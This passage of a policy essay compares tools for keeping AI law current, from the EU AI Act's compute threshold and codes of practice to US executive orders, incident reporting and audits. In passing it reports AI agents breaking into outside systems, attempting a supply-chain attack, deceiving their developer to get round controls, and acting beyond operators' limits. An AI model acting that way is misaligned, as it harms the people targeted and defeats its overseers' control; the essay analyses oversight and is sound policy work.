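| December 2023 | The European Parliament and member states agree on its main points | 32 |
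| August 2024 | The Act comes into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |

The Commission's first draft regulated AI by its use, in hiring or policing for example, and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and the rules for the most capable models took shape only after that. The Act then needed another two years after it became law before the Commission could fine a company for breaking them. (The EU has since postponed its separate duties for high-risk systems.)

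### What happens during the wait

During a 24-month legislative process, the length of cyber task that AI can complete grows 8-fold at AISI's first estimate of the doubling time and about 34-fold at its later one. If models could manage a one-hour task when drafting began, then by the time the law took effect they could manage a task lasting a full working day at the first rate, or most of a working week at the second. Over the Act's 63 months, even the slower rate implies growth of about 240-fold.

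American states have moved faster. California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026, about a year after its introduction. But the legislature had already spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill's introduction, California also took almost two years.

These growth factors do not measure how out of date a law will be. The trend covers only cyber tasks and could flatten, and its measured speed depends on how testers run the test. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that letting agents use more computing power changes which tasks they can solve and "how fast the frontier appears to move".

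A law becomes outdated only where it relies on a fact about the technology. A duty to report serious incidents is equally useful whether models can work for an hour or a week, but a list of dangerous models, or a numerical threshold meant to identify them, can be wrong within a year. Comparing the pace of AI progress with the pace of lawmaking is therefore most useful for deciding which parts of a law should be easy to change.

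The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly proposes a narrow British bill on frontier AI safety that would leave thresholds, testing methods and reporting formats to expert authorities. It also argues that AISI should not be the regulator, because companies trust it as an independent technical body. Britain has no such bill, but other governments and AI companies have tried several ways of keeping rules up to date.

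| Tool | What triggers it | Who decides | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Training uses more than a set amount of computation | The developer counts, and a regulator can challenge the count | A regulator or legislature resets the number |
| Capability threshold | Tests show a defined dangerous ability | Usually the developer | The developer rewrites its policy |
| Code of practice | A company signs it | The code's drafters and the regulator | The drafters issue a new edition |
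| Incident reporting | Something goes badly wrong | The developer, at first | A regulator or legislature revises the definition |
| Independent audit | A date or a new model | The auditor | Standard-setters revise the test |
| Review or sunset clause | A date | The legislature | The legislature renews, amends or drops the rule |
| Reserve power | Ministers judge that there is a danger | Ministers | Ministers lift or extend the measure |

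### Counting computation

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers).

Computation is a crude measure of danger, but developers know roughly how much they will use before the model exists, whereas capabilities can be tested only afterward. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the Act's preamble, developers can know this because training requires them to allocate computing power in advance. They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it.

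The threshold weakens as developers learn to get more from the same computation. If efficiency improves r-fold a year, the computation needed after t years for the capability that once took 10^25 operations is

C(t) = 10^25 / r^t

If training efficiency improves 3-fold each year, then after three years a developer could match a model that had only just crossed the EU AI Act's threshold with about 3.7 × 10^23 floating-point operations, less than 4% of the original computation. At 6-fold, the developer would need about 4.6 × 10^22, less than 0.5%. In either case, the Act would not presume that the new model posed systemic risk.

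The slower rate has some support. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to 3-fold a year. The estimate ranged from five to 14 months, so the true rate could have been above 5-fold a year or below 2-fold, but 6-fold would be outside that range.

It is less clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the EU wants to catch every model as capable as those that worried legislators in 2024, it should lower the threshold, by a factor of 27 in three years at the slower rate. The rules would then eventually cover university laboratories and small companies. To catch only the most capable models of the day, the EU should probably raise the threshold, because the leading companies keep using more computation.

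The European Commission seems to lean towards using its threshold to track the most advanced models, rather than to cover every model above a set level of danger. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes updates as a way to keep singling out "the most advanced models", and says the Commission could change the threshold or add others. With two thresholds, it could pursue both aims separately, placing light duties on any model above an old danger level and heavier ones on models at the frontier.

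The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law. It consults experts from the member states and then adopts the change, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three more months, but even six months is far quicker than passing a new law.

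The Commission does not appear to have used the power so far. The official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gave the threshold as 10^25 on 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act came into force. The Commission may have judged the number still adequate, since the leading models all exceed it comfortably, but the words "when necessary" make it hard to prove that an update is overdue.

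The computation threshold isn't final in individual cases either. The Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's number of users or access to tools. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities do not justify the label (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Using computation as a first filter and capability to settle disputed cases is a reasonable design, but the Commission will need to find an unusually capable small model before it can designate one.

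### If-then commitments

A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that triggers a stated duty or response when a model reaches it. Companies usually write it into an if-then commitment. For example, if a model could give an amateur substantial help with making a biological weapon, the company must have certain security measures and safeguards in place before going further.

Sixteen companies promised to publish frontier AI safety policies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies set thresholds for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and for AI that can copy itself or automate AI research.

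Some thresholds have worked as intended. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent models had crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their developers had responded with stronger security and deployment protections. They did not first need proof that a model had helped build a weapon. In that respect, if-then commitments are a practical answer to the evidence dilemma.

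The commitments can also cause delays. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Every model now has to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV reported. Six weeks is less than a third of the doubling time at AISI's later rate, but a long time for a company with rivals close behind.

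However, OpenAI had tightened its requirements after the Hugging Face break-in, so an accident largely prompted changes that a threshold should trigger in advance. The company also writes the standard, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Both groups can disagree with the engineers, but they belong to the same organisation, and no outside authority can overrule them.

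*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applies the idea to recursive self-improvement. Government would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that point would have incentives to shift resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. This would be less drastic than a pause, since the company could keep its staff and chips busy.

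Choosing the measurement is difficult because OpenAI, Anthropic and METR each track something different. A company could cross a threshold on one measure while staying well below it on another. A government would also have to collect the figure itself or require companies to report it, because a threshold gives companies a reason to stop publishing it.

### Codes, and the standards Britain has promised

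A code of practice turns a broad legal duty into detailed steps. The EU published one for general-purpose AI in July 2025, after independent experts had drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the AI Act either way. Those that sign can show compliance by following the code, while those that refuse must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

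The AI Office can update the code quickly because it can arrange a new edition of the code without reopening the Act. The refusals show the code's limits but not necessarily a failure, since both companies still have to obey the law. Without the law, a company that disliked the code could ignore it.

Britain's approach doesn't have that legal support. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage frontier AI, partly because risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. AISI offered to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

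Seven weeks later, 10 Downing Street made a more ambitious promise that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami in December. AISI does not appear to have published them as of early December. Its list of publications in late November did not include them, and on 3 December Narayan was still talking about developing standards with India and other countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

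AISI can build on the first guidance on evaluating AI from a network of institutes from countries including the United States, Japan and Kenya, along with the EU. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which the network completed in July. Agreeing on how to test a model is easier than agreeing on what a developer must do when the model fails, but only the second kind of agreement would restrain developers.

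Voluntary standards can gain force over time. A court may use one to decide whether a company was negligent, and an insurer or government buyer may require companies to follow it. Legislators can also refer to an existing standard in a later law, which saves them from writing one in a hurry. This only works if the standard is specific enough for others to tell when a company has broken it.

### Reporting incidents

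A duty to report incidents doesn't depend on forecasting AI progress, but someone still has to define what counts as an incident. Definitions written for earlier technology may not cover what AI agents do.

Three American agencies tried to fill this gap on 16 October 2026 with ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. They coined the term "SI control incident", with SI standing for super intelligence, for cases where an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions nobody instructed it to take. Examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident.

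The definition covers near misses separately, which is useful because operators can learn as much from an agent that almost escapes as from one that succeeds. But it excludes an agent that an attacker has tricked with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat it as having been instructed. An investigator may need weeks to establish whether an attacker tricked the agent, and a company that waited for the answer before reporting would leave other companies without a warning in the meantime.

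NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to share incident details with the government voluntarily, and with the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies must still obey any reporting laws that already apply to them.

California's SB 53 is compulsory but narrower. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, and defines most of these by the harm they cause. Loss of control of a model, for example, counts if it leads to death or injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The American agencies' voluntary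 definition fits the break-in much better.

The EU's code is stricter on this point, asking signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. OpenAI had signed the code, and on 20 July it traced the attack, the first major incident, to its own agents. But the Commission could not enforce the duties behind the code until 2 August, 13 days later and more than five years after the EU proposed the Act.

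AISI's experience supports disclosure. The institute published a report on its agents' unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. It later described the security changes it had made to its tests, and on 23 October examined why the model involved, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they use. Other testers could learn from these accounts. AISI's experience is weaker evidence about companies, which have more reason to stay silent because they have customers and share prices to protect.

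### Independent audit

An audit checks whether a company does what it says. The American agencies advise developers to use independent outside auditors. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei included auditing and independent evaluators in the principles for AI legislation he proposed in November. An internal audit team checks a company's controls and reports to its leadership. It can see more than an outsider, but the company pays its salaries.

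AI auditors have far fewer agreed rules to check against than financial auditors do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies test for dangerous abilities, but calls this "a snapshot of current practices" because the science is advancing so quickly. An auditor who followed last year's practice might in good faith approve a model that would fail this year's tests.

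Access is the other weak point. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study, and AISI had trouble getting new models in September. Asked about AISI's restored access, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". The EU already makes access to its market conditional in this way. The approach could work for Britain if companies want British customers enough to accept inspection, but they could respond by releasing new models there later. A condition on sales would also have little effect on a model that a company uses only in its own American laboratories.

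### Expiry dates and powers held in reserve

A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule by a set date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the definitions requires another bill. This protects companies from sudden changes by officials but brings back some of the delay the review was meant to reduce.

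A sunset clause ends a rule unless legislators renew it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 went from introduction to royal assent in six days, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Most of its temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and MPs voted every six months on whether to keep them. The expiry date made it easier for Parliament to accept sweeping powers on weak evidence.

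An AI law due to expire in 2028 could lapse just as models became more dangerous, because Parliament was busy with an election. Legislators can avoid this by making renewal automatic unless somebody objects. The AI Act does this for the Commission's power to issue delegated acts, which lasts five years at a time. But automatic renewal also makes it easy for an outdated rule to survive without anyone examining it.

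Reserve powers let a government act without passing a new law, so it can impose and lift restrictions faster than a legislature could. In mid-2026 the American government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models under export controls, citing geopolitical risks, and lifted the controls weeks later. OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of approved users (The News' *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases*).

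Britain has general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and within 30 days even if it does. Ministers might be able to use them to disconnect a British data centre running an escaped AI agent, but not to stop AI training in California.

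### What the American state laws add

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, largely follows California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and allow the state to punish a company that doesn't follow its own plan. This makes voluntary if-then commitments in those plans legally enforceable.

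| Law | Models or companies covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk models: above 10^25 operations, or designated | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
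| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American threshold is ten times the European one. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, developers will need only about two years to do with 10^25 operations what once took 10^26. The revenue test lets small developers avoid the fullest duties, which is sensible if capability requires huge budgets. But AISI's tests suggest that cheaper models are catching up. On cyber tasks, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Rules that bind only the largest companies may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous cyber skill by less than a year.

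The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual operating expenses. The laws probably rely more on publicity, since a state attorney general who accuses a company of breaking its own safety plan could damage its reputation with customers and investors.

California's law requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This requirement is particularly well suited to fast progress because most rules apply only once a company releases a model, and the summaries could warn officials earlier. However, the company decides how to assess the risk.

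### Vague, captured or never triggered?

The first complaint about flexible rules is that they are too vague to enforce. Under the American incident practices, for instance, a company should resume training only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, but a reckless leader could be satisfied with almost any level. The state laws may even encourage companies to be vague, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a promise to run specific tests than a promise to take appropriate care.

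Supporters of broad rules reply that a regulator can add detail later, when it knows more. This works in the EU, where the Act's broad duty comes with a detailed code and a Commission that can demand information, but it is less convincing where no regulator has the power to add the detail. The American practices also show that voluntary guidance can be precise. For example, they include blocking agents' network access except to approved destinations, which an inspector could check quickly.

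Secrecy can have the same effect as vagueness. The White House has asked companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but does not plan to publish how it evaluates them. Reed Albergotti's Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* acknowledges the critics' point that nobody would accept secret safety tests for medicines or cars. Albergotti replies that there is no mature method to hide yet, and that the government has good reason to keep what it learns about cyber weapons private. The second reason is a fair one for withholding test results, but it doesn't explain why the government can't publish the rules for deciding whether a model passes.

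One worry is regulatory capture, in which the companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They know the most about the technology, so AISI intends to develop best practice with them. In September, OpenAI proposed common measurements and incident-reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* and said the United States should lead. A standard that matches what OpenAI already does would be a greater burden on its rivals than on OpenAI. Fist and colleagues share the worry and oppose any new regulatory apparatus that a few companies could misuse to concentrate power.

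If governments kept the companies out, they would write rules based on a misunderstanding of the technology. Askland made the same objection to ignoring the pacing problem. Governments can limit the companies' influence by publishing drafts, paying independent experts to take part and letting smaller developers comment. These steps protect against capture but slow down rulemaking. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is mild evidence that the code's drafters did not simply write down what every large company wanted, although the terms may have suited Meta's rivals.

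The third complaint, that flexible rules are never triggered, is wrong about company policies but may be right about governments. Developers have strengthened protections after models crossed weapons thresholds, and have delayed training and releases. The Commission can update its computation threshold but had not done so by July 2026. Companies immediately blame an official who triggers a rule needlessly, while the harm from waiting may never be traced to anyone.

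American export controls had a different problem. Washington used them quickly, but it had not published which abilities would lead to a suspension or what companies could do to end one. A legislature could combine the two approaches by publishing a threshold, giving officials a deadline to respond when a model crosses it, and requiring a written explanation if they decide not to act.

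## How the United States, the European Union and China weigh growth against security

In 2026 officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing could all read about the same models and the same break-ins, but they responded very differently. To compare their official documents, it helps to ask what each government writes about the speed of AI progress, what it fears most, what it prioritizes, and what it has done. Its actions are a check on the other answers, since officials write strategies partly to impress voters, investors and rivals.

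### The first American rules and their repeal

In his executive order of 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden wrote that "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" compelled the United States to lead. He worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of their safety tests. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

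Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this, so the decision did not depend on new evidence about AI. A president can issue an executive order without waiting for Congress, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. The federal government gave up its power to demand companies' test results, and by June 2026 it was asking them to provide access to their models voluntarily.

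Trump's alternative was the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which lists more than 90 policy actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Trump wrote in it that breakthroughs in AI could "reshape the global balance of power", and the plan presents winning the AI race as necessary for both the economy and security, as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports. The plan also recommends testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on how to interpret and control them.

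If security means staying ahead of China, a faster-growing AI industry makes the United States safer. Growth and security then conflict mainly when the danger comes from an American model.

### Thirty days' notice

By spring 2026 the US government had begun to see American models as a danger too. In its summary of the order Trump signed on 2 June, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that advanced AI can "autonomously identify previously unknown vulnerabilities" and carry out complex cyber operations with little human input.

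Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Earlier drafts asked developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 90 days before release. The final order asks for 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

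The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that a model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any authority to require a licence or approval before release. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

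Thirty days helps defenders who can move quickly. A power company could use the new model to look for holes in its own network before criminals get the same tool. But an organisation that takes 50 days to fix a flaw, as British public bodies once did, would still be exposed for almost three weeks after release, even if it found the flaw on the first day. The 30 days also start only when a company is ready to release a model, which may be months after its own staff began using it. And because the threshold measures cyber ability, a model that was dangerous only in biology, or only because it evaded its operators, might never be covered.

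Outsiders could not judge how the scheme worked in practice. In September a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the full framework while it considers writing safeguards into law.

Sharing models with the government is voluntary, but a company that declines knows the government has other ways to apply pressure, because in mid-2026 the administration used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models for several weeks. That suspension was more drastic than most of the licensing rules the administration rejects.

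### Faster adoption by the military

On 5 June, three days after the cyber order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Trump complained that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". He gave officials 120 days to change procurement so that soldiers and intelligence analysts could get the newest models, and to close the gap between what those users can access and what the public can.

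The memorandum deals with speed mainly through yearly reviews. The defence secretary had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and must then review it annually because of AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities". Agencies must also review their own guidance each year. Annual reviews are frequent for military policy, but the length of cyber task that AI can complete would grow almost sixfold between reviews at the rate AISI later estimated.

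In the memorandum, Trump worries about foreign rivals, dependence on a single supplier, and the possibility that an American company could switch off a system in use. No company may be able to disable or materially alter an AI system that the armed forces rely on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

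These clauses follow a dispute with Anthropic. According to The News International's *US plans to accelerate development and use of AI for national security* (2026), the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon sees a supplier that can veto a mission as a security problem. But a company's restrictions are also one of the few outside limits on how a government uses the company's model, and the memorandum weakens them.

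Trump's national security memorandum keeps some safeguards. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, requires agencies to test them, and forbids unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. How effective these safeguards are depends partly on a classified annex and on guidance that the agencies write for themselves.

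### An accord without legal force

The summer's break-ins made American companies look less able to control their own models. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
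2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement does not name a common auditor or a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

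Three of the four layers are inside the company, and the third depends on an auditor that the company chooses. The auditor reports to the board and has no stated duty to tell the government or the public what it finds. This could still help if a board is willing to overrule its executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside OpenAI had noticed the problem, but nobody had the authority to make the executives listen.

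The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports. In early December, the companies promised to have their internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of 2026, and their board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, though they may never see the audits.

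Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The White House explained that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists coined the older term (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The administration thus presents the speed of progress as an American achievement, whereas Burnham presented it as a warning.

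### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. Under its charter, it is to recommend better ways of responding to incidents under existing powers. Officials said the force would treat the industry as the primary manager of risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

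The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, so its deadline falls in mid-February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber security, biosecurity and the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. Earlier that week, the force's leaders had warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

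A warning like this matters more if companies know the penalty. The force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers. The government can also withhold contracts or impose export controls. The leaders seemed to want companies to have a duty to report incidents within a set number of days, but none of these measures creates one.

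According to CNA, the members met on 12 November and discussed national standards for reporting AI incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December. Renewing it would be among the cheapest measures the US government could take, and would make sense under any forecast of AI progress.

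The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. It will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It therefore focuses mainly on what people do to or with AI, rather than on what AI agents do without instructions.

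American agencies can respond to fast progress when the remedy is clear. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that the latest AI models had led to discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they urged companies to upgrade sooner because AI's abilities were changing so fast, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They did not name the affected systems, which is prudent but leaves banks unsure what to replace first.

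### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has been firmer about limiting state AI laws than about limiting AI companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to limit these laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

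In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. The proposal would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In July the FTC sought comments on a policy that would treat some state laws as already overridden. Neither measure is a statute, and their opponents argue that only Congress can override state law.

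Companies reasonably object to following 50 different sets of state AI rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, says inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

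Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, argues that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but keep state authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also criticised a provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act that would override state laws for three years, telling a conference that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks imply growth of roughly 23-fold or 200-fold over three years. Freezing state rules for that long is therefore much riskier in AI than in, say, insurance law, unless federal officials can update their own rules in the meantime.

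The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the likely outcome. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used. It originally would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to set minimum requirements that states may exceed. The new version would also require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

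Under Trahan's version, courts or officials would have to decide when a state law is "more protective", and companies could still face different rules in different states. On 22 November, the bipartisan National Governors Association proposed a division much like Fiefia's. The federal government would oversee national and international risks, and states would govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). This division suits frontier AI better than Trahan's version because an escaped agent can cross state lines.

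### Would restraint hand China the lead?

Clayton gave the clearest version of the administration's argument when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He thinks coming second would increase known and unknown risks, "particularly from our adversaries", while coming first would leave the United States better able to deal with them. Officials also say that excessive regulation could weaken the country against China, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

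The argument has merit. A country with much better AI could gain a military and economic advantage that others could not easily reverse, and American safety rules would not bind a Chinese developer. If the United States slowed down alone, the most capable models might come from companies that Washington cannot regulate.

But the conclusion also depends on the proposed restraint slowing American companies enough for them to lose the lead. A long pause might do that, but incident reports, outside audits and reviews before release hardly would. If a company keeps training its next model during a 90-day review, each model comes out about 90 days late, but the delays do not add up. The AI Futures Project puts the gap between a leading company and a follower at about a year. On that estimate, the difference between the 90-day review in the drafts and the 30-day review in the final order is too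 short to change who leads.

The administration's trade policy also fits poorly with the argument. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since stopped. Officials have defended chip sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be right, but a government that thinks a few weeks of safety testing could endanger its lead should worry at least as much about selling its rival chips that would help it catch up.

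A report by India Narrative argues that American strategy will depend on developers' assurances until the government can assess advanced systems independently. This is too strong for cyber security, where the NSA runs its own tests, but much closer to the truth for the risk of losing control of AI systems. The accord leaves companies and their auditors to measure that risk, and the federal centre that might check their work has a budget of about $10 million a year.

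These two arguments are largely compatible. A government that wants to lead also needs to know whether its best models follow their operators' instructions, because a model that does not would be unreliable for attack and even more so for defense.

### The European Union: competitiveness and the AI Act

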